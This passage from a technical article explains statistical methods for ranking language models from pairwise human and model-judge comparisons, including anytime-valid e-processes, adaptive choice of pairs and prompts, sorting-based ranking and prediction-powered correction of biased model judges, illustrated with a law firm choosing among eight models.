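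Some pairs won't be settled on any realistic budget. B and C are 5 points apart, and separating them would take about 68,000 direct comparisons even with the ideal bet. With the five stakes above, the gambler would probably never settle this pair, because even a 3% stake is too large for a gap below about 5.2 points. Kuang and Xia (2026) proved in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* that, for exact ties at the boundary of the top K, a valid method with a 5% error rate stops at most 10% of the time. An evaluator who monitors continuously therefore needs a maximum budget, after which the remaining questions stay unresolved.

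### What direct comparisons leave out

Each gambler uses only direct comparisons between two models, which in the example supply a quarter of the information about the gap between them. If the evaluator kept comparing all 28 pairs until the order of C and D was settled, this would take about 28 × 1,400, or 39,000, comparisons. A fixed plan that uses the fit and corrects for all 28 pairs needs 10,900 for 80% power at the same gap.

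Dropping models recovers much of the difference. The evaluator can stop comparing a pair once it is settled, and can remove a model once the question about it is answered. If the question is which models belong in the top three, H could leave after about 125 comparisons with each opponent and G after about 180. If every pair took exactly its average number of comparisons, the total would fall from 39,000 to about 13,500. That is still more than the fixed plan needs, and the estimate assumes ideal bets.

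Certified orderings can also be chained. If C is certified above some model X, and X above D, then C is above D, provided that preferences are transitive. This doesn't help with C and D, the hardest pair in the example, because no model's score lies between theirs.

The gamblers need extra comparisons, but they let the evaluator drop several assumptions. They don't require the Bradley-Terry formula or a convention for counting ties. They also let the evaluator reuse answers, which would make the ordinary standard error too small. An unusually good answer from C may win several comparisons, but the gambler betting on C against D sees only one of them, and the Bonferroni correction remains valid when the gamblers' results depend on each other.

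### Human comparisons and shared test questions

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERPANT, a method for ranking models from pairwise comparisons by human judges. It runs an e-process for each ordered pair with the Bonferroni correction used above and extends the certified orderings by chaining. It also uses earlier results to choose the next pair to compare, as in a tournament, and has a version that looks only for the top K models. Because the e-processes control the error rate throughout, the evaluator can pause after any verdict and report the orderings certified so far.

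On a benchmark with an answer key, every model answers the same questions and gets a score on each. Khosravi and Huo designed rank confidence sequences for this case and state that the method doesn't cover pairwise comparisons. The gambler bets that one model will outscore another on the next question. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores. When the scores rise and fall together, much of the variation between questions cancels out, so the gambler needs fewer questions.

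An alternative to the Bonferroni correction starts with a list of all possible orderings of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it tracks the wealth of gamblers who would not be expected to profit if that ordering were true, and discards the ordering once their average wealth reaches 20. It then reports whatever the remaining orderings have in common. The method can report something false only if it has discarded the true ordering, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the threshold doesn't grow with the number of pairs. In simulations with six models, this certified about 7% more true orderings than a Bonferroni correction after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000. Most of the benefit of early stopping therefore comes from the betting, and using the simpler Bonferroni correction loses little.

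The largest savings come from dropping models. Khosravi and Huo replayed recorded results for 395 language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and dropped each model once its top-three status was certified. Settling all 395 models took about 344,000 answers, or 6.2% of a full evaluation. Settling only the twenty highest-scoring models took a larger share of their full evaluation, 31% (about 87,000 answers), because their scores are much closer together.

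The 6.2% is also the best result among the six benchmarks tested. On the others, covering all 395 models took 15% to 47% of a full evaluation, and on four of them a few models near the boundary remained unresolved. All these figures refer to a model's rank on the benchmark's own questions, asked in random order, and don't show how models would rank on new questions.

The amount of evaluation needed also depends on when models are dropped. In a simulation with twenty models and 5,000 questions, certifying the top three took 22% of a full evaluation when each model was dropped as soon as its own status was settled, compared with 84% when all the models had to continue until the last one was settled. Certifying the complete order took 90%, even when models were dropped early. After a model is dropped, its gamblers keep the wealth they had at that point, and the model can't return.

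Kuang and Xia further reduced the amount of querying for evaluators who need only the top K models. Their method, PACE, keeps a list of possible top-K sets and tests each one by betting against it. Each bet focuses on the models that seem wrongly included in or excluded from the set. For most questions, a selective version queries only the models whose place in the top K is still in doubt. It occasionally queries all the models so that any it skipped earlier can be reconsidered.

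PACE was tested on pools of 15 models from six benchmarks. To find the top five, the selective version used 35.5% to 38.4% fewer answers than rank confidence sequences with models dropped. To decide whether a named model was in the top five, it used 45.6% to 68.4% fewer. The second question can take far fewer answers because a near-tie between two other models at the boundary doesn't matter if the named model is well above or below it. A law firm deciding whether to keep its current supplier may need to settle only the second question.

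Those savings apply to small pools. Fifteen models have 3,003 possible top fives, while 395 models have about 78 billion, so listing every candidate set soon becomes impractical. Kuang and Xia also drew the questions as an endless random stream, which removed the advantage that rank confidence sequences have when a benchmark is finite.

### Repeated runs and robot trials

A model's score can change each time the same test is run, because the model samples its answers at random and a model judge may grade them differently. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built BB-EDGE for evaluators who repeat a complete benchmark and check the ranking after each run. They ranked models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, over 20 runs. In 9 of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20,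 always because three closely matched models changed places.

BB-EDGE treats independent questions as separate bets within a run and groups related ones, such as the turns of one conversation, into blocks. It sets each block's stake in proportion to the block's share of the benchmark. Without that rule, a gambler could profit by betting heavily on the questions that suit one model, even if the two models have equal averages. On GSM8K, BB-EDGE certified 41 of the 45 orderings among ten models after two runs, 67% fewer than its strongest competitor needed.

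Two runs provide many bets, because a full run of GSM8K has 1,319 questions. The result depends on those questions being independent within a run. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared cache or a common source of randomness in the grader can break this condition, and that the problem won't be visible in the table of scores. If in doubt, an evaluator can treat each complete run as a single bet, which is safer but slower. As with rank confidence sequences on a fixed benchmark, the certificates apply only to the questions in the benchmark.

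Robot trials are even scarcer, since each one ties up a physical machine. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot's actions, which are commonly tested in 20 to 30 trials each. Before the first trial, it divides the permitted error rate among the pairs of policies. It can give larger shares to pairs that simulations or earlier experience suggest will be easy to separate. When it settles a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs, so they need less evidence. It also directs more trials to policies in undecided pairs.

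AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with a guaranteed error rate. Inaccurate prior information makes it slower but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, as long as the evaluator fixes each pair's share of the error rate in advance. The law firm could apply the same idea by using a public leaderboard to decide which pairs of models get larger shares.

### A few scheduled looks

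An evaluator who schedules the looks in advance can use Stuart Pocock's 1977 method instead of an e-process. The method, long used in clinical trials, applies the same stricter margin at every look. For one pair of models and five evenly spaced looks, a margin of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall chance of declaring a false difference at 5%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to recorded scores of models that answer questions about images. It compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models and checked the results after each batch of questions. For pairs more than 2 percentage points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used the whole benchmark without a conclusive result. Many of these close pairs needed fewer questions when the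 evaluation could also stop once it had shown that the two models were within 2 points of each other.

Arviv and colleagues' headline saving of 80% is for estimating a single model's score to within ±2.5 points, which is easier than ranking models. They also report that their sequential tests separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But the sequential tests could continue to about 14,400 questions, so some of that difference comes from having more data. They note that the fixed-sample test is more powerful for the same number of questions.

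Their tests control the error rate for each pair separately, with no correction across pairs. Khosravi and Huo tried a similar design with ten looks at the data on twenty simulated models. It settled every model's top-three status in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for rank confidence sequences with about the same amount of evaluation. Adding a Bonferroni correction reduced the 56% to 3%. Part of the gap with rank confidence sequences arises because the scheduled tests treated the 5,000 questions as a sample from an endless supply, while rank confidence sequences accounted for how few questions remained.

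### The price of being able to look

An e-process must limit the error rate at every possible stopping point, so at any given point it has less power than a test planned for that point. In a single test of C against D at the 5% level, a fixed plan of 780 comparisons has 80% power, while an e-process with the ideal bet would have certified C by then in about 67% of runs. The difference is larger early on. A test planned for 200 comparisons would detect the gap 29% of the time, while the e-process would have detected it by then only about 5% of the time.

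Khosravi and Huo found a smaller disadvantage to allowing early stopping on real benchmarks, where they compared their method, rank confidence sequences, with fixed-sample rank intervals for the twenty highest-scoring models. After a quarter of the questions, the fixed-sample methods certified up to eight percentage points more of the true orderings. By halfway, rank confidence sequences had caught up with the best fixed-sample method on five of the six benchmarks and were four points behind on the sixth. Even this comparison probably favours their method somewhat, because its bets account for the limited number of questions left. Human comparisons on fresh prompts have no fixed total, so the law firm should expect a larger disadvantage from using a method that lets it check results early.

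In exchange, the evaluator gets protection against a wrong guess about the gap. The table gives the average number of comparisons before stopping in a test of two models at the 5% level. The fixed plan and the five scheduled looks both have 90% power to detect a gap of 35 points. The last row uses the mixture of five stakes.

| Plan | Equal models | 35-point gap | 100-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
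| Fixed plan | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Five scheduled looks | 1,220 | 710 | 260 |
| Continuous monitoring | usually the maximum budget | at most 1,100 | at most 140 |

If the gap is about as large as planned, the scheduled looks need the fewest comparisons on average, although an unlucky run can reach 1,260. If the gap is much wider than planned, continuous monitoring needs the fewest. If the models are equal, both ways of stopping early need more comparisons than the fixed plan.

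The choice can depend on how often anyone will see the results while collection could still stop or change. If anyone will see them only once, a fixed plan is best. It suits a firm that has already bought a batch of 5,600 judgments and would gain nothing by stopping halfway. It also allows full use of indirect comparisons and gives the narrowest margin.

An evaluator who needs to check the results only a few times, on known dates, should schedule these looks in advance, and two to five are usually enough. With several models, the simplest correction is to divide the error rate among the looks as well as the pairs. With four looks at the example's data, at 1,400, 2,800, 4,200 and 5,600 comparisons, the final margin is 43 points instead of 38. The evaluator could certify G and H as outside the top three at the first look, but B and E would be unresolved at the last, although a single analysis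 of the same 5,600 comparisons certifies both. This correction also assumes that the evaluator keeps comparing all the pairs evenly. Removing G and H after the first look would make the later data depend on the earlier results, which the ordinary margin doesn't take into account.

The evaluator should use an e-process if nobody can predict how often people will check the results, or if models may be dropped partway through. This applies to a public leaderboard that updates with every vote, and to a firm that pays for each judgment separately and has little idea whether its candidates are 10 points apart or 100. Before the first verdict, the evaluator should write down the list of models, the rule for the stakes, the threshold and the maximum budget. The stopping time can then remain open. The evaluator also needs to reserve a share of the error rate at the start for any model added later,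 because the threshold of 1,120 covers only the original 56 ordered pairs.

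## Choosing which models and prompts to compare

An even round robin assigns as many comparisons to A and H, which are 140 points apart, as to C and D, whose order determines the top three. About 50 comparisons are usually enough to show that A is better than H, so most of that pair's 200 add little. An evaluator can move the extra comparisons to a closer pair, and can also pick prompts on which two models are likely to differ. Both choices can save money, but they can also bias the ranking if the analysis doesn't account for how the evaluator made them.

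### Choosing pairs by their uncertainty

In 2024, Chatbot Arena gave more votes to the pairs whose win rates were least certain. The standard error of a pair's win rate is √(v/n), where v measures how much its verdicts vary and n is the number of comparisons so far. One more comparison reduces it by

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

and Chiang and colleagues drew each pair with a probability proportional to this reduction. A pair with 50 comparisons was therefore about eight times as likely to come up as an equally noisy pair with 200. Uneven sampling also changes how often each model meets each opponent. To correct for this, they weighted every verdict by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, so that the scores still reflected an even mix of opponents.

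They tested the rule on votes simulated from scores they had fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the table of pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairs. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairs, a saving of only 5%. The rule probably helped so little with the scores because it treats each pair's win rate separately, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit already combines evidence from many pairs.

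*Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs to improve the scores directly. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much evidence one comparison provides on average. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the better model wins with probability p, a comparison provides p × (1 − p) information about the gap between the two models. This is 0.25 for equal models, 0.21 for A against H, and only 0.08 for models 400 points apart, because the verdict is so predictable.

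The method then picks pairs by one of two standards. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimated scores. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the joint confidence region for all the scores. On simulated and real data, the method gave more reliable results and used information more efficiently than existing methods. In the example, however, the scores are so close that an even round robin is nearly the best plan by either standard. Neither standard depends on which ranks matter, so using either one would move few comparisons to C and D.

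### The case for even coverage

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) warn in *UNICBE* that uneven sampling can bias the scores when the budget covers only some combinations of models and prompts. They measured this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, using GPT-4o as the judge and scaling the scores to average 1. Scores based on a single prompt differed from the full-data scores by more than 0.25 on average. Scores based on a single opponent, with all the prompts, differed by only about 0.05. With few comparisons, covering many prompts is therefore more important than covering many opponents.

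UniCBE scores each combination of two models and a prompt by multiplying three weights, and always picks the combination with the largest product. The first weight halves for each time the two models have been compared, and again for each time either has already answered the prompt. The second is larger for pairs with less certain win rates. The third halves with each comparison a model has had, which directs comparisons to newly added models.

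With 15 models, UniCBE reached a correlation above 0.995 with the full-data scores using over 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling. When a new model was added every 2,000 comparisons, it needed over 50% fewer. Removing the weight for even coverage hurt performance most. Chatbot Arena's rule also beat random sampling with GPT-4o as the judge, but not with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose judgments are noisier.

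A correlation of 0.995 shows that the scores are accurate overall, but close models may be ranked in the wrong order. An evaluator who needs the top three can still focus extra comparisons on C and D if those comparisons cover the full range of prompts.

### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

A sorting method can rank all the models without comparing every pair. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, it assumes that X beats Z and skips that comparison. Merge sort first sorts the models in pairs, then merges these short lists into longer ones. To merge two lists, the evaluator compares the best remaining model from each, moves the winner to the new list and repeats. Quicksort picks one model, compares every other model with it, splits them into a better and a worse group, and does the same within each group.

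Sorting k models means comparing roughly k × log₂ k pairs, while a round robin compares all k(k − 1)/2. Merge sort needs at most 17 of the 28 pairs for eight models, 213 of 1,035 for 46 models, and 3,332 of 90,951 for the 427 models on Arena's text board.

Sorting can save a much smaller share of comparisons than of pairs, because the pairs it skips are mostly easy ones that need few comparisons. A sort has to compare every pair of neighbours in the final ranking directly, since no other verdicts can imply their order. In the example, skipping A against H would save fewer than a hundred comparisons, while B against C and D against E would still need tens of thousands each. A wrong verdict can also affect more than the two models compared, because the sort uses it to decide which pairs to compare next.

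### Choosing prompts without biasing the result

Some prompts separate two models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. An evaluator who used only the programming prompts would need few comparisons to find a winner but would not know which model was better overall.

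Reweighting lets an evaluator favour informative prompts and still answer the original question. Suppose that half of the law firm's work concerns leases and half concerns mergers, and that C beats D on 70% of lease prompts and 40% of merger prompts. C's overall win rate is 55%. If the firm draws 80% of its test prompts from leases, C's raw win rate rises to 64%.

To correct this, the firm weights each verdict by p/q, where p is the prompt type's share of the firm's work and q is its share of the draws. Lease verdicts get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and merger verdicts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the estimate back to 55%. Because each merger verdict then counts four times as much as each lease verdict, 100 weighted comparisons are roughly as informative as 64 unweighted ones. Every type of prompt also needs some chance of selection, since weighting can't make up for a type that is never drawn.

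Another approach is to have people judge only the prompts on which two models' answers differ most in meaning. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, then compute Elo ratings from the verdicts. This avoids paying people to compare nearly identical answers, but the models must first answer every prompt in the pool, so it saves only on judging. Unless the evaluator reweights the verdicts, they show which model is better on prompts where the two disagree, which may not match the ranking on ordinary work.

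### Combining sorting with prompt choice

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built a ranking method that chooses both which models to compare and which prompts to use. A sorting algorithm picks a pair of models, and an e-process with one gambler betting on each model tests which is better. The algorithm then uses the result to pick the next pair.

Before each comparison, a language model reads the unused prompts along with ten earlier prompts and their verdicts. It names ten prompts likely to separate X and Y and estimates X's chance of winning on each. It doesn't see the answers, so X and Y only need to answer the prompts that the method selects. For the gambler backing X, the best probability of drawing a prompt is proportional to

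p × (ν/(1 − ν))^π

where p is the prompt's share of the target mix, π is X's chance of winning on that prompt, and ν is the overall win rate of whichever model is ahead. This formula favours prompts on which X is likely to win. The corresponding formula for the other gambler favours prompts that suit Y. The method mixes the two sets of probabilities in proportion to the gamblers' wealth and adds a small chance of drawing any prompt.

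After each verdict, the method multiplies each gambler's wealth by the result of the bet and by p/q. This keeps the bets fair, so bad predictions from the language model can slow the test down but can't raise its error rate.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, where X has a 90% chance of winning on one and 60% on the other. The formula gives the first prompt 58% of the draws instead of 50%. By their growth-rate formula, this reduces the number of comparisons by only about 9%, even with perfect knowledge of the win rates.

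For two models that are close overall, the formula implies that choosing prompts perfectly divides the number of comparisons needed by about 1 + 4V, where V is the variance across prompts of one model's chance of beating the other. If that chance has a standard deviation of 0.2, this reduces the number of comparisons by 14%. The reduction can't exceed one half, because V is at most ¼. In the paper's simulations, choosing prompts reduced the number of comparisons by about 27%.

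The method also sets a separate error tolerance for each pair. It uses a pilot of 20 comparisons to estimate how quickly evidence will accumulate, then chooses the tolerances that minimise the predicted total number of comparisons. It limits both the sum of the tolerances and the sum weighted by how lopsided each pair is. If only the first limit matters, a pair's tolerance is inversely proportional to the growth rate of its evidence. C against D would then get about 15 times the tolerance of A against H.

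That makes sense for a method meant to produce an order that agrees with most verdicts, because swapping two close models contradicts only slightly more verdicts. It is a poor choice for finding the top three, where the main mistake to avoid is putting C and D in the wrong order. In the experiments, the tolerance could rise to 0.99, and at that level a single verdict can settle the order of a pair.

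### Results on three datasets

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replayed recorded comparisons from three datasets. LMArena's dataset has about 140,000 human comparisons. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has 16,000, also from Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback has 63,000 comparisons with synthetic preferences. From each dataset, they took a large group of models in which every pair had been compared.

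The measure of quality is agreement, the share of verdicts that match the order, averaged over all pairs of models. A random order has 50% agreement. The table shows the quicksort version with adaptive tolerances.

| | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models ranked | 46 | 19 | 17 |
| Share of comparisons used | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Agreement | 61.0% | 59.3% | 74.7% |
| Agreement, Bradley-Terry on all data | 62.6% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
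| Share of Bradley-Terry's gain over chance | 87% | 95% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because even a random order gets 50%. On LMArena, Bradley-Terry gains 12.6 points over chance and quicksort gains 11.0, or 87% as much. The merge sort version used similar amounts of data but achieved less of Bradley-Terry's gain (80%, 85% and 98%).

Average agreement is a weak test of whether closely matched models are in the right order. If X beats Y in 51% of comparisons and the two are adjacent in a ranking of 46 models, swapping them changes average agreement by only 0.002 percentage points. A ranking that achieves 99% of the attainable gain in agreement may therefore still have the top three models wrong.

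Most of the saving comes from sorting and early stopping, as the share of comparisons used by different versions of quicksort shows.

| Error tolerance | Prompts | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every pair | Uniform | 15.6% | 28.4% | 14.5% |
| 5% for every pair | Chosen | 15.0% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| Adaptive | Uniform | 13.4% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Adaptive | Chosen | 9.7% | 21.8% | 6.8% |

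With adaptive tolerances, choosing prompts reduced the number of comparisons by 20% to 43%. With a 5% tolerance, the number fell on UltraFeedback, changed little on LMArena and rose slightly on PPE. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that choosing prompts helps more when tolerances are high because a few informative prompts are then enough to end a test.

Some of the saving also comes from accepting more errors. When every pair had the same tolerance, equal to the average of the adaptive ones, quicksort with chosen prompts used 11.1% of the data on LMArena, 22.3% on PPE and 11.9% on UltraFeedback. Varying the tolerance by pair therefore saved a lot of data on UltraFeedback but almost none on PPE. On LMArena, the fixed 5% tolerance used more data than the adaptive version but kept 94% of the gain over chance, compared with 87% for the adaptive version.

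In separate tests of single pairs, choosing prompts took fewer comparisons than sampling them uniformly in only 57% of trials on LMArena and PPE and 59% on UltraFeedback. The LMArena figure has a margin of ±7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Picking the prompts whose answers had the least wording in common was worse than uniform sampling on all three datasets and did better in only 41% to 44% of trials. This is some evidence against choosing prompts by how much the answers differ, although overlap in wording is a cruder measure than the difference in meaning that Feng and colleagues use.

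Using the language model cost between 2 and 10 cents for each human comparison it saved, while the law firm pays 20 dollars for a comparison.

### Why the tests were less than 95% accurate

With a 5% tolerance, the pairwise tests identified the correct winner in 91.7% of trials on LMArena, 85.7% on PPE and 97.5% on UltraFeedback. The two figures below 95% are consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the chance that a test reaches the threshold for the wrong model. A test can also run out of recorded comparisons before it reaches the threshold.

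PPE has only about 78 comparisons per pair. On average, that is enough for a 5% test only if the stronger model wins at least about 64% of the time, but in PPE it wins about 61% on average. A sort needs a winner for every pair it compares, so it has to use a guess when the data run out.

The "correct" winner is also uncertain, because it is the model with more wins in the same small dataset. Among ten top models in PPE, only 22 of the 45 pairs differed significantly from an even match in an exact test. The merge sort put 10 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, and nine of those were among the other 23.

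The method outputs a complete order without rank intervals, so a reader can't tell which places the data support and which are guesses. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave the same number of comparisons to SERPANT, which reports only the orderings it can certify. It certified none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6% on PPE and 37% on UltraFeedback. A more focused method might have certified more, because SERPANT spreads its comparisons over all unsettled pairs, but these results show that a complete order can rest on very little evidence.

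Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved a guarantee for the whole order. The chance that any wrong verdict changes the sort's output is at most the sum of the error tolerances for each pair. But merge sort can require verdicts on 213 pairs for 46 models. With a 5% tolerance for each pair, the sum is over 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the sum to 5% would take nearly three times as many comparisons per pair. An evaluator who needs only the top three could instead use a sort that uses few comparisons to find the models near the boundary, then certify their placement with new comparisons.

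### When uniform sampling wins

Choosing prompts can be worse than drawing them at random, even with perfect predictions. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) simulated evaluating a single model on 500 questions and measured how many it had to answer before the interval for its accuracy was narrow enough. One betting method, given the model's true chance of success on every question, still needed far more answers when it chose the questions expected to add the most evidence than when it drew questions uniformly at random.

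The reweighting causes a problem because it gives a very large weight to the answer to any question that had a very small chance of selection. The gambler has to keep every stake small to avoid losing more money than they have on such an answer. When testing whether the accuracy is 50%, uniform sampling allows stakes of up to 0.67 on the method's scale. If the least likely question has a tenth of its uniform probability, the limit falls to about 0.10.

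The test used by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applies its weights outside the bet, so the stakes can stay large, but it is also sensitive to extreme choices. If the test drew only 10 of 200 equally common prompts, the weight would divide the gamblers' wealth by 20 at every draw, while a winning bet could at most double it. The test can therefore make the favoured prompts only moderately more likely to be drawn than the rest.

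In five simulated settings, Hsu and Shekhar also tried predictions learned from earlier models. No way of choosing questions was best in every setting, and uniform sampling with the betting method was competitive in all five. Their results concern one model's accuracy on synthetic data, so they don't show how often uniform sampling would outperform other methods with human comparisons. But they are a reason to test any method of choosing prompts against it.

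Actively choosing questions can be much more useful when there are good records of earlier evaluations. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) used the results of about 2,200 earlier models to predict which questions on a fixed benchmark a new model would answer correctly. Their method used these predictions to choose questions, then weighted the answers to correct its estimate. Its confidence intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling, with as little as a fifth of the queries. Without earlier results on the target benchmark, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many queries as their method. A law firm with a new set of contract prompts is closer to having no earlier results, so uniform sampling from its real mix of work is a sensible default.

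### Moving comparisons from A and H to C and D

In the example, choosing which pairs of models to compare is a safer way to save comparisons. If a pilot or a public leaderboard has already shown roughly where the eight models stand, the evaluator can move all 200 comparisons planned for A against H to C against D before collecting any of the 5,600.

Direct comparisons supply a quarter of the information about the gap between C and D, so doubling them raises the total information by a quarter. The standard error of the gap falls from 12.3 points to 11.0. An even round robin would need 7,000 comparisons to reach this precision, so moving 200 comparisons improves the estimate of this gap as much as adding 1,400, which would cost the law firm 28,000 dollars.

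The evaluator loses very little. The standard error for A against H rises to about 14 points, but those models are 140 points apart. The comparisons between A and H contributed nothing to the estimate of the gap between C and D.

If the fitted scores came out the same as before, the margin for C against D, corrected for all 28 pairs, would fall from 38 points to just under 35, so C's 35-point lead would barely exceed it. B's lead over D and C's lead over E, both 40 points, would still exceed their margins, so the data would be enough to certify A, B and C as the top three. But if C's true lead is 35 points, a new evaluation would have only about a 51% chance of certifying C above D, up from 39%.

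The evaluator has to choose the new plan before collecting these comparisons, because the ordinary margin doesn't account for adaptive choices. The plan also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Weighting all pairs equally, as Chiang and colleagues did, would give some protection if that model is wrong, but it would lose over a third of the gain in precision and require at least a few comparisons between A and H.

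Moving too many comparisons to C against D would be a mistake. If the evaluator spent half the budget on that pair and spread the other half evenly over all 28 pairs, the margin for C against D would fall to 19 points, but the margin for B against D would rise to 48 points. That is more than B's 40-point lead, so B's place in the top three would become unresolved.

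## Adding model judgments to scarce human ones

The law firm can make better use of a fixed number of human verdicts by moving comparisons between pairs. It can also have a language model judge many more comparisons, at a few cents each instead of the 20 dollars it pays for a lawyer's verdict. A model judge may favour different answers, so it can't simply replace the lawyers, but the firm can use a modest number of human verdicts to measure the difference and correct for it.

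### Narrow intervals around the wrong ranking

Suppose the firm's lawyers prefer C to D in 55% of comparisons, but a model judge biased toward D's longer answers picks C in only 48%. After 100,000 comparisons by the model judge, the 95% interval for C's win rate runs from 47.7% to 48.3%. Because the interval is entirely below 50%, the firm would wrongly conclude that D is the better model. More model judgments would only narrow the interval around 48%.

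Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that model judges tend to favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers that contain lists. These biases can change a ranking because they help some models more than others, whereas a bias that raised every model's score equally would not. They can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model being tested gets right whatever the judge gets right. Any other question that a model answers correctly is one the judge got wrong, so the model's answer is marked wrong, and the best model receives the lowest score.

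A model judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still rank models incorrectly. If it agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, a model's measured win rate can be off by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge can reliably order only models whose true win rates differ by more than 30 points. Random errors do much less harm. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, and it preserved the ranking on MMLU almost perfectly.

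### Correcting the model judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many model verdicts with a few human ones. The model judge evaluates N comparisons that no person has seen, and also the n comparisons that people have judged. The estimate of a win rate is then

model judge's average on the N comparisons + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the n comparisons

Suppose the lawyers prefer C in 55% of 200 comparisons. The model judge prefers C in 50% of the same 200 and in 48% of 10,000 others. Because the judge's figure for the 200 is 5 points below the lawyers', we add 5 points to its 48% and estimate C's win rate at 53%. The judge's bias cancels on average, however strong it is, because it affects both of the judge's percentages equally, provided that the 200 comparisons are a random sample from the same mix as the 10,000. If the lawyers judged only leases,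 the correction might be wrong for mergers.

Written another way, the estimate starts from the human average and adjusts it:

human average + λ × (model judge's average on the N − model judge's average on the n)

Here the model judge picked C more often on the lawyers' 200 comparisons than on the rest. That suggests the 200 happened to suit C, so the estimate moves down from 55%, by an amount that depends on the weight λ. The first formula has λ = 1, which is too large for a mediocre judge. If the human and model verdicts have equal variance and correlation r, the correction term has 2(1 − r) times the variance of a human verdict. At r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so the method is no more precise than the human verdicts alone, and below 0.5 it is less precise.

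The best weight is λ = r/(1 + n/N) when both verdicts vary equally. In the example it is about one half for r = 0.5, and the estimate becomes 54%. With this weight, the variance is

(variance from the human sample alone) × (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

When model judgments are plentiful, n/N is close to zero, and adding them has about the same effect as multiplying the number of human judgments by 1/(1 − r²). For evenly matched models and an unbiased judge, r is twice the agreement rate minus one.

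| r | Agreement between human and model | Human sample multiplied by, N very large | N = 10n | N = n | Margin in the example (points), N very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.32 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.26 | 3.79 | 1.68 | 17 |

The last column shows the formula applied to the eight models. A Bradley-Terry fit to an even round robin depends only on each model's share of wins, so the evaluator can replace those shares with corrected ones and fit as usual. With r = 0.5 for every pair, the margin that corrects for all 28 pairs falls from 38 points to about 33. If C's lead over D stayed at 35 points, the evaluator could certify C above D and complete the top three, but the correction can also change the lead. If the true gap is 35 points, the chance of certifying C above D in a new evaluation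 rises from 39% to about 57%.

### Rank intervals from mixed judgments

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 12 models in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024), using recorded Chatbot Arena votes. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to judge the same comparisons. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 6,336 comparisons (96 per pair of models) and kept the human verdicts for 990 of them (15 per pair). They built rank intervals by counting certified pairs and compared these with intervals based on all 6,336 human verdicts.

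With GPT-4 as the only judge, the intervals were narrow but often wrong. The most likely rank differed from the one in the full human data for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human verdicts reduced this to 3 of 12 and made the intervals wider. Combining the human verdicts with those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance between narrow intervals and consistency with the full human data than using the 990 human verdicts alone, and GPT-4 helped most.

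These trials can't measure coverage, because nobody knows the models' true ranks. In a simulation with eight models and known ranks, intervals from 50,000 judge-only comparisons had coverage of 38%, 13% and 0% for three increasingly inaccurate judges, against a target of 90%. Coverage of the mixed intervals rose with the number of human comparisons.

The mixed intervals are also wider than they need to be. Chatzi and colleagues rank one model above another only if a joint confidence region for all 12 win rates excludes a tie between the two. At a 5% error rate, this requires a gap of about 4.6 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction for the 66 pairs requires 3.4. Switching to Bonferroni could give the same precision with little more than half the comparisons.

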